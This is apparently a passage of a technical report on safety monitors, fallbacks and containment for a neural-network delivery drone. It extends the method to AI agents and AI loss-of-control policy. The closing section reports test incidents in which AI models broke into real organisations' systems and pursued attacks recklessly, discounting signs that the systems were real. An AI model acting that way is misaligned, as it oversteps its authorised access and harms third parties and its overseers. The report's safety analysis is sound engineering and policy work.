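| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet (5,700 to 6,900 m) | Held, with gentle bobbing near the limits |
| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | A straight line | Held, although the pilot kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds |
| All three, with an altitude floor only | One test lasted 10 minutes | Geofence and floor held; small overshoots in load |

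Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the load slightly exceeded its limit. They had capped the commanded load rather than the actual load, which overshot because the aircraft's real response was more complicated than their model of it. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. A wider margin would probably have prevented the overshoots.

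The bobbing occurred because the filter and the pilot kept pushing against each other. A stronger backup would reduce it, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limits. This reason does not apply to the delivery drone, because nobody needs to preserve the network's authority.

A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits is in some ways a harder test than a network that makes mistakes. But a network can change its commands many times a second and could set off fast motions that the simple model leaves out, so a similar test with a learned controller would be valuable. Tests by other groups would also be valuable because Singletary runs a company that develops this technology.

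Earlier tests by members of the team are closer to the delivery drone's situation. Their filter brought a four-rotor drone to a stop from more than 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence, again with a human pilot giving the commands.

Blending does not fit ASTM's standard well, because the standard requires exactly one source of commands at any time. A designer who wants to use blending should discuss this with the authority early.

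### Correcting what the network sees

A network can also give a bad command because its information is wrong. The monitor can then constrain the command, or it can correct the information and let the network decide again. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared the two approaches in a simulation of crowded delivery traffic. (GNSS is the general name for satellite navigation systems such as GPS.)

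About 65 drones flew on crossing and merging routes in each simulated episode. Once a second, a network trained by reinforcement learning commanded each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counted as a near collision. Zongo and Wei corrupted the satellite readings in the most misleading way possible, so that drones seemed further apart than they were and appeared to be separating when they were approaching each other. At full strength, positions could be wrong by 60 m in each direction and speeds by 2 m/s.

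Both filters first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings. The action filter used a control barrier function to rule out commands that would be unsafe in that situation, while the observation filter gave that situation to the network as if it were the real one. With the best setting, the observation filter made each pair of drones appear up to 84 m closer together in the network's input.

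| Strength of the corruption | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over the levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Correcting the observations cut near collisions by about 90%, but constraining the actions gave no measurable improvement. The action filter nearly always found a command that satisfied its safety rule, so the rule evidently did not capture what keeps drones apart in heavy traffic.

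Zongo and Wei explain that the rule looked only one second ahead, using the distance between two drones and their closing speed. The network had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period, and the action filter interrupted them. When they made the rule more sensitive to closing speed, the action filter did worse, and at the highest setting it was worse than no filter. The observation filter left the network's learned behaviour intact and only made it more cautious.

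This explanation also helps reconcile the result with the F-16 tests. The F-16's filter simulated a whole escape turn before deciding how much to intervene. Similarly, the delivery drone's h includes its full braking distance, and the edge of the operational volume does not move or react. Constraining commands should work much better for the delivery drone than among dozens of drones that all adjust to one another.

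The comparison has other limits. The action filter could choose among only three commands. Zongo and Wei designed its rule by hand and added it after training, though they point out that other researchers have had better results by training the rule and the network together. Zongo and Wei also assumed that every drone knew its heading correctly.

Correcting observations when the satellite readings were already accurate increased near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. The size of this increase is uncertain because each setting was run for only 100 episodes, which gives about two near collisions without the correction and eight with it. An operator could reduce this harm by switching the correction on only when the receiver reports poor reception, although a skilled attacker might keep the reception looking good.

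The observation filter also can't guarantee safety by itself, because safety still depends on how the network responds. An action filter can guarantee that its rule holds if a suitable command exists and the filter's model is right. The delivery drone can use both, so the monitor could give the network a position 3 m closer to the edge than the readings suggest, and still override the network if it fails to brake.

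### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also look for signs that the network may not handle its current inputs reliably, before the drone does anything dangerous. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys such monitors for networks that interpret sensor data, such as camera images. The delivery drone might use such a network to choose landing spots.

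| What the monitor examines | How it could work for landing spots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A second network compresses and rebuilds the image, and a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar scene | The second network may find different things familiar |
| Internal layers | The monitor compares the pattern of active neurons with patterns from training | Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing which layers to watch |
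| Outputs | The monitor looks for low confidence, or for a landing spot that flickers between frames | Networks are often confident and wrong |
| Other sensors | A laser scanner checks that the chosen ground is flat | It can check shape and distance, but not what an object is |

The usual formula for a network's confidence score only scales the outputs so that they add up to one, so a score of 0.99 for "flat ground" does not mean that the network is right 99 times out of 100. Another way to estimate the network's uncertainty is to run it several times with some neurons randomly switched off and see how much the answers vary. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods that are provably accurate are too slow to use in flight, and the faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough.

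Researchers often test these monitors on a mix of two image collections, one that the network trained on and one that is unfamiliar to it. They set the monitor to accept 95% of the familiar images and measure how many of the unfamiliar ones it catches. But an unfamiliar image is not always dangerous, and the network can be wrong about a familiar one. Ferreira and colleagues report that when researchers tested whether such monitors caught the network's actual errors, most missed many of them and raised many false alarms.

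Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, describe a monitor that rejects dark, overexposed or blurred photographs before a network uses them to inspect welds on car axles. In an independent test with 11,000 images, it caught at least 90% of the seriously degraded ones but also raised many false alarms. The test did not measure how many wrong verdicts on welds the monitor would have prevented.

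Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose the delivery drone's network chooses a bad landing spot in 10 of 1,000 landings. A monitor that catches 90% of bad spots and rejects 5% of good ones would catch 9 of the 10 bad spots and miss one, but it would also reject about 50 good ones. About five in six of its alarms would be false.

The consequences of those alarms depend on what the drone does next. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing the monitor as part of the whole system, to find out how much harm it prevents, how much danger remains and how often it stops the system unnecessarily. They describe an aircraft-taxiing experiment in which a combination of four monitors prevented every runway departure in the test set. The aircraft could make an emergency stop, which is fairly safe on a taxiway. The delivery drone would have to climb away and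 try elsewhere, which uses battery power.

Much of this also applies to the network that flies the drone, though its 20 inputs are much simpler than an image. A check that each input lies within its training range is easy to write and verify, but would miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, such as two gusts from opposite sides. A more sophisticated detector might catch the combination, but would also raise false alarms. Its alarms would suit a mild response, such as limiting the drone to 15 m/s, which cuts the stopping distance from 105 m to 30 m and does little harm if the alarm was false.

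### Moving the burden of proof

Nagarajan and colleagues largely accept that adding a monitor to a network nobody can prove safe means having to prove the monitor safe instead. They require the trusted parts to have the same level of assurance as the function whose errors they guard against. If an error in the flight controller could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet the strictest software level.

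That level is much easier to reach for the boundary monitor than for the network. A stopping-distance calculation takes a few lines of code, so an assessor can use the usual methods of tracing each line to a requirement and testing it. The backup can be less efficient than the network because it only has to be safe. The evidence also remains valid after the network is retrained, as long as the drone itself does not change, and ASTM lists faster updates of the untrusted part as one of the benefits. A monitor might also help the designer persuade EASA to accept a lower software level for the network, but the two would have to agree on this before the design is complete.

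The makers still have to prove what the delay, the worst wind and the weakest braking are, because even perfect code can't make up for worn motors.

A monitor also protects only against the hazards it was designed to detect. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides about ASTM's standard, states that surprises in a learned component will not affect the system's safety. That is true only if the monitor covers every relevant hazard. A drone that descends smoothly towards children at a collection point may be far from the edge of its volume, so the boundary monitor would not intervene. Detecting the children would probably take a camera and another neural network, which is as hard to prove safe as the first. This limitation is therefore minor when the monitor is enforcing the boundary but serious during landing.

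Even with a monitor, designers still need evidence that the network itself flies well. ASTM warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor design. A network that flies badly would also trigger the backup more often, and each use is another chance for the backup to fail.

### Sensors that both controllers share

The most serious weakness of a simple monitor may be its source of information. Suppose the network and the monitor use the same satellite receiver, and interference makes the drone appear 30 m further from the edge of its operational volume than it is. The network does not slow the drone, and the monitor acts at an apparent distance of 108 m. The drone is actually 78 m from the edge and needs 105 m to stop, so it overshoots the edge by 27 m even though both components worked as designed.

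The Birgenair crash was similar, since the captain's display and the autopilot probably relied on the same blocked airspeed probe. Kaakai and Raffi list a principle of industrial design that a monitor should not share a dangerous failure with the function it monitors. A second satellite receiver would protect the delivery drone against a broken receiver but not against interference, which would affect both.

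Motion sensors offer a more independent check. A computer can use the acceleration they measure to calculate how far the drone has moved, but small errors build up. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² shifts the calculated position by 2.5 m after 10 seconds and by 90 m after a minute. The input manager in ASTM's design can use motion sensors to catch a sudden 30 m jump in the satellite position. A false signal that drifts slowly would be much harder to catch, because the drift could look like ordinary error in the motion sensors. A camera that recognises landmarks, or radio beacons along the route, could help with slow drift.

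When two position sources disagree, the monitor may be unable to determine which is right. It should then use the position closer to the edge, even though this will cause some unnecessary stops. Designers should also check the backup controller's inputs, because braking to a hover requires an estimate of the drone's speed, and that estimate may come from the same satellites.

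## Designing the fallback and containment

When the delivery drone's monitor overrides the network, a fallback has to fly the drone or bring it down. Designers have four main choices of fallback, and a drone may need several in sequence. Containment limits how far the drone can go if every fallback fails.

| Fallback | When it works | Main weakness | On the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover to a person | There is time to spare, and the person can see what is wrong | People respond slowly, and their times vary widely | The pilot chooses a landing place while the drone hovers |
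| Simpler controller | Engineers know a manoeuvre that works from every state where the monitor may switch | It still needs working motors and sensors | A hand-written controller brakes to a hover |
| Safe stop | A harmless place is within reach | The place may be harmless only in ordinary conditions | The drone lands at a site chosen in advance |
| Ending the flight | Nothing else works, and few people are below | The machine comes down wherever it happens to be | A separate device cuts the motors and opens the parachute |

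*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts fallbacks by what the machine can still do afterwards. A fail-safe car stops, a fail-degraded one continues with restricted performance, perhaps just far enough to reach the hard shoulder, and a fail-operational one has enough spare equipment to carry on as normal. Stopping is less useful in the air, because a hovering drone uses up its battery and has to land within minutes.

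### Handing over to a person

UN Regulation 157 has set rules since 2021 for cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it must keep driving until the driver does. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop by itself, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the signal unless it has a severe failure. It is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 m in those 10 seconds and another 160 m while stopping.

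Most drivers take over in much less than 10 seconds. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages for individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers who held a phone or looked away from the road were slower. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Some of them would have missed the 10-second deadline, though they might have hurried if they had known about it. Drivers may also steer badly at first after taking the wheel. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

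For the delivery drone, even the average response is too slow. At 15 m/s, the drone crosses the full 40 m width of its contingency volume in 2.7 seconds, before the pilot has done anything. The pilot also has to work out the problem from a screen, and the radio link adds a delay. A handover becomes useful once the drone is hovering, because the pilot then has a minute or two to decide where it should land.

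A remote operator can't help if the connection fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a remotely driven car should not simply brake when this happens. If a human driver is following, a rear-end collision is likely even when the car brakes no harder than a person would. The car therefore needs a dedicated system that can take it to a better place to stop without help.

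### Automatic recovery on the F-16

ASTM's F-16 example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service with the US Air Force in 2014. Starting from the aircraft's present state, its computer repeatedly simulates an escape in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a margin. The autopilot flies the escape when the path is about to cut into the margin.

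The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. To avoid nuisance activations, it acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. Collision prevention comes last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a pilot who kept losing control to the system for no good reason would probably switch it off.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g, and the aircraft dived. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about 8,800 feet (2.7 km), at a speed of more than 650 knots (1,200 km/h), and pulled it out of the dive. A fallback that handed control to the student would have been useless because the student was unconscious.

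Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. This evidence is stronger than that for most safety devices because the flight recordings show where each aircraft was heading. But this count leaves out any flight in which the system acted too late or not at all, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

The delivery drone's monitor can act earlier than Auto GCAS because there is no pilot to get annoyed by false alarms and switch it off. The false alarms still have a cost, which the makers can calculate.

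### Rules for a safe stop

The usual fallback for a driverless car is to stop. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, but Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that it is only the least risky state available at the time and may still be unsafe. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and interference by a passenger, and the right thing to do next depends on the reason. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of the stop and the stopping strategy also affect safety after a fault.

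The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation was not yet in force in early December. The countries concerned have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation 185.

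The regulation contains few pass-or-fail tests. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, and on monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use, according to the drafting group's co-chair in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

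The drafters called the stop itself a "mitigated risk condition", a weaker claim than "minimal risk". A companion text, meant for countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, uses the same term. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May amendment to the companion text. In a table covering this fallback, the amendment sets a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157.

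The companion text also dealt with collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, commented on the February draft and quoted a requirement that a vehicle remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Alliance objected that there may be no such person nearby in much of the United States.

The draft's reporting requirements were weaker. Manufacturers had to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. In April SAE noted, in another document indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, that they would not have to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. A regulator who relied on these reports could therefore count a stop as successful even if the vehicle was blocking the entrance to a fire station.

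Few rules also cover what happens after the vehicle stops. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle may leave its stopped state only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for returning to traffic, and none at all for removing a vehicle whose fault persists. The industry is still agreeing on vocabulary. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

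### A car that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its recall report that November that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and responded by moving the car out of traffic. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scrape with another car, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could otherwise have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would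 probably not have revealed the fault.

The pull-over worked as a manoeuvre, and it would have left the car in a better place than the middle of the road. It was unsafe because the software had misjudged the situation. The delivery drone could make the same kind of mistake. If it touches someone while landing, a backup controller that treats the contact as a gust will try to restore the hover and keep the propellers turning next to the person. The makers should program the controller to stop the motors after any contact near the ground.

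### Cars that should have moved on

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

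According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California commission that licenses robotaxi services, the cars coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed the usual number and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle of an intersection. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

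Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Most were reported between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers, because suspending a service doesn't clear its cars from the road. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold.

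SFMTA acknowledges that it can't use its records to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It also thinks the records undercount the incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. The evidence supports the claim that stopped cars delayed some emergency crews, but it doesn't show how much harm the delays caused.

Each car's decision to wait was reasonable on its own, but hundreds of cars relied on the same limited staff as their fallback, and a single event made them all need help at once. Suppose 14 employees each answer one request a minute. They can serve 800 cars that each send one request an hour. But if 400 of those cars reach dark signals at the same time, the last one waits almost half an hour. Some of the cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular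 cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake could overload the same employees with other kinds of requests. According to the county transport authority (SFCTA), the city and Waymo agreed at a later hearing that companies relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

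Neither moving nor staying put is safe in every case, since Cruise's car should have stayed where it was and Waymo's cars should have moved. A fallback has to be simple enough to verify, which limits how much information about its surroundings it can use. Designers can compensate by preparing the places where it will be used. The delivery company can choose landing sites that people can't enter, and it can check that there are enough of them. If a storm sends all ten drones to a site with room for two, the other eight need somewhere else to land.

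### A failure-rate budget

The makers can estimate how often the drone will lose control by adding up the ways in which the network, the monitor and the fallback can fail together. All the figures here are illustrative:

- The network gives 0.02 dangerous commands per flight hour, or one every 50 hours.
- The monitor misses 1% of them.
- It also raises 0.05 false alarms per hour, or one every 20 hours.
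- The fallback is a contingency procedure, braking to a hover and then landing at a prepared site. It fails 1% of the time.

If d is the rate of dangerous commands, m the share that the monitor misses, f the rate of false alarms and q the chance that the fallback fails, the rate of loss of control is

L = d·m + [d(1 − m) + f]·q

| How control is lost | Calculation | Losses per hour |
|---|---|---|
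| The monitor misses a dangerous command | 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| The monitor catches it, but the fallback fails | 0.0198 × 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| A false alarm triggers the fallback, which fails | 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | 0.0009 |

The total rate is just under the SAIL III limit of 0.001 per hour. More than half of it comes from false alarms, when the network was flying well. Halving the false alarms would reduce the rate to about 0.00065, while improving the monitor so that it missed only one dangerous command in 1,000 would reduce it only to about 0.0007.

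Now suppose that the only fallback is to end the flight. Since SORA counts an unplanned termination as loss of control, every alarm, true or false, is then a loss:

L = 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 per hour

That is one loss every 14 hours, 70 times the limit. By SORA's measure, a drone with a monitor connected only to a termination device would be worse than one with no monitor, since the network alone would cause 0.02 losses per hour. Ending the flight therefore makes sense only as the last fallback.

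The rate of 0.0009 per hour leaves only 0.0001 of the SAIL III limit for weather, crew mistakes and broken motors. EASA's traditional split would allow only 0.0001 per hour for all technical problems together. The makers could reach that figure with the same network by making the monitor and the fallback each ten times more reliable, so that each fails once in 1,000 times. The rate would then be about 0.00009 per hour.

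Testing a fallback takes much less effort than testing a whole drone, because the makers can trigger it on purpose. By the rule of three, 300 successful activations in a row support a failure rate below 1%, and a test team could fly those in a few weeks. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000. The activations have to start from the conditions in which the monitor would intervene, including strong tailwinds and heavy parcels. The monitor's 1% failure rate is harder to establish, because the network may produce dangerous commands that the makers didn't think to test.

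### What a shared cause does to the sum

The budget multiplies the probabilities as though a dangerous command told one nothing about whether the monitor and fallback would work. Suppose instead that 5% of the dangerous commands come from satellite interference, and that the same interference always defeats the monitor or the fallback. These events happen 0.001 times per hour, and each is a loss of control:

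| Source | Losses per hour |
|---|---|
| Interference defeats everything at once | 0.0010 |
| The monitor misses another dangerous command | 0.0002 |
| The fallback fails after another dangerous command | 0.0002 |
| The fallback fails after a false alarm | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.0019 |

The rate has more than doubled, to almost twice the limit, even though every component is as reliable as before. A better monitor would hardly help, and neither would a second copy of the fallback that used the same receiver. Even if only 0.5% of dangerous commands, or one per 10,000 hours, had a shared cause, they would use up nearly all the remaining margin.

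Flight tests are unlikely to reveal a cause that rare. The makers would need about 30,000 hours of test flights to rule it out with 95% confidence. They have to look for shared causes in the design instead, by listing everything that the network, monitor and fallback all depend on, such as the battery, the satellite receiver, the processor and an assumption about wind. They can then remove each dependency or test what happens when it fails. During satellite interference, for example, the fallback could use motion sensors to slow the drone and a camera to monitor the ground as it descends.

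### Four containment criteria

Once the drone leaves its operational volume, control is already lost, and the aim is to bring it down before it reaches people the risk assessment did not count. EASA expects the crew or the drone to start emergency procedures as soon as the drone reaches the edge of that volume. The adjacent area, where a drone that flies away might crash, lies beyond the ground risk buffer. SORA extends this area to the distance the drone can cover in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km. For the delivery drone that distance is 5.4 km, so the adjacent area includes the town as well as the villages.

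Containment can have low, medium or high robustness. The level an operator needs depends on the aircraft, the SAIL, the average population density of the adjacent area, and whether a large outdoor gathering is within 1 km. The requirements cover four points:

| Criterion | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Staying in the operational volume | No probable single failure takes the drone outside, or it leaves less than once per 1,000 flight hours |
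| Ending the flight | Procedures, equipment or both begin to end the flight as soon as the drone leaves |
| Size of the ground risk buffer | At the simplest, the buffer is at least as wide as the drone is high; stricter levels also take account of wind, delays and how the drone falls |
| Staying in the buffer | At the stricter levels, no single failure takes the drone beyond the buffer |

The fourth criterion also has a numerical side, the rate of one flyaway per 10,000 hours in ARPAS-UK's calculation.

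The simple rule for the buffer can make it too narrow for a fast drone. At a height of 100 m, the delivery drone would get a buffer 100 m wide. If its motors stop at that height, it falls for about 4.5 seconds, and at 30 m/s it travels about 135 m horizontally in that time, ignoring air resistance. A one-second delay before the motors stop adds another 30 m.

A parachute softens the impact but can let the wind carry the drone further. At a descent rate of 5 m/s, the drone takes 20 seconds to descend from 100 m, and a 10 m/s wind moves it 200 m in that time. A buffer wide enough to allow for this drift might include part of a village and so raise the whole operation to SAIL IV. The makers could avoid this by flying lower or more slowly near the edge, or by opening the parachute later.

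### An independent termination system

Designers usually meet the stricter criteria with a flight termination system that is separate from everything else on board. On the delivery drone, this could be a small circuit, with its own battery and position source, that cuts power to the motors when the drone crosses the edge. The pilot could also trigger it over a separate radio link. No failure in the flight computer should prevent it from working.

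Independence matters even more here than for the monitor. If the drone has the original budget's 0.0009 losses per hour and termination fails one time in ten, it would fly away at most 0.00009 times per hour, within the 1 in 10,000 that ARPAS-UK describes. But if satellite interference also disabled the termination system, all 0.001 shared events per hour would become possible flyaways, and the rate would be about 0.0011 per hour, more than ten times higher.

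The circuit could cut the motors whenever it lost its position for, say, 10 seconds. This would stop the flyaways, but every satellite signal interruption of that length would end a flight and count as a loss of control. Faults in the circuit would also cause losses. If it cut the motors by mistake once every 2,000 hours, it would add 0.0005 losses per hour and raise the original budget to 0.0014, over the SAIL III limit. A termination system has to work every time it is needed and rarely trigger when it isn't, and these aims conflict.

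### Why a network can't easily do the containing

At the stricter levels, SORA also covers development errors in software and complex electronic hardware. If such an error could directly lead to flight beyond the ground risk buffer, the developers must follow an industry standard or a method that the authority accepts as adequate.

For ordinary code, DO-178C is an obvious choice. No equivalent standard exists yet for a network trained by reinforcement learning, so the makers would have to persuade the authority to accept their own method.

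The word "directly" gives designers an easier way to comply with the rule. Without a separate termination system, one bad command from the network could send the drone over the buffer and into the town, so the rule would cover the network. If the drone has such a system, a bad command can still take it out of its volume, but the termination system would also have to fail before the drone left the buffer. The rule then applies mainly to the termination software, which might be a few dozen lines of code that compare the drone's position with a boundary. Some designers may prefer a circuit with no software.

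The network can still help. A learned vision system might be much better than a fixed rule at steering a failing drone away from a road, so the makers could let it choose the landing place while the drone is inside its volume. But the circuit must still stop the motors at the edge if the network chooses badly. This can sometimes make the result worse, for instance when the circuit drops the drone onto a path that the network was about to steer it past. An authority will probably accept that risk, because it can check the circuit but not the network.

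At SAIL III, the designer's own statement can be enough, but it covers containment only if the containment's claimed robustness is low or medium. If the operation needs high robustness, for example because of the population nearby, EASA must verify the containment design, whatever the SAIL. The operator should therefore work out the containment level before the design is final, since that level could require an outside review of a drone that otherwise needs none.

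## Applying the method to general-purpose AI agents

The delivery drone's network only turns 20 sensor readings into six motor commands. A general-purpose AI model can write a letter, a computer program or a business plan. Companies also build AI agents by connecting such models to computers and letting them work alone for hours, typing commands, opening web pages and sending messages. Policymakers use "loss of control" for the risk that people can no longer keep such an agent within limits, but their definitions differ from SORA's and from one another.

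### Definitions in AI policy

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Barrett and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, which covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts from different countries, defines loss of control more narrowly, as one or more AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

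California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control as a "catastrophic risk" only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

The EU's definition is the closest to SORA's because it describes people losing an ability, which can happen before anyone gets hurt. But it doesn't put a number on "reliably", so two assessors could disagree about whether the definition covers a model that ignores one instruction in a thousand. The International AI Safety Report's definition would leave out a drone that flew out of its volume and came back under control a minute later. SB 53's reporting rule would leave out a crash in an empty meadow, so an early warning would go unreported.

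### The Code's duties and their enforcement

The Code's safety duties apply to providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. A provider must write a safety framework, assess a set of risks that includes loss of control, decide whether each risk is acceptable, reduce those that are not, and report serious incidents. It must also divide responsibility for risk among its staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and relates them to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

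An aviation engineer would recognise most of this. The main difference is that under SORA every operator works to the same target for limiting deaths, while the Code lets each provider propose and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the AI Act's obligations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

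By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urges the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. In SORA's terms, such declarations give low assurance. Checking more of them would take staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

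### Tests that reached real systems

One of the incidents behind those questions shows how the drone method applies to an agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that the company's Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment on 9 September.

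In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in an invented scenario. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to enter. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

A closed network was supposed to contain the models, but it was missing from the start. As is normal for such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, so little else could stop them.

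The system also left its intended operating domain, because the test was designed for a closed simulation, not the real internet. Hawkins and colleagues' guidance calls for an argument that a system stays safe during such unplanned excursions. Anthropic had no evidence for such an argument because it had never tested the system in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

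One of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after concluding that the systems were real. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. Under SORA, that stop would count as luck, as would a headwind that happened to halt a drone before the edge.

The definitions give different verdicts on these incidents:

| Definition | Do the incidents count as loss of control? |
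|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Arguable: staff could have stopped the runs, but did not know that they needed to |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No: people could still stop the models |
| SB 53's reporting rule | Apparently not: Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries |
| SORA's rule, adapted to computer networks | Yes, from the moment a model went outside the test environment |

The adapted SORA rule is the easiest to apply because an investigator can check it against a network log. It works only if someone has defined the boundary beforehand, and the instructions in these tests did not specify one.

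### Recording more than one cause

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had changed its assessment, finding that the models had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

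The first explanation had critics. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and later retreated from that claim.

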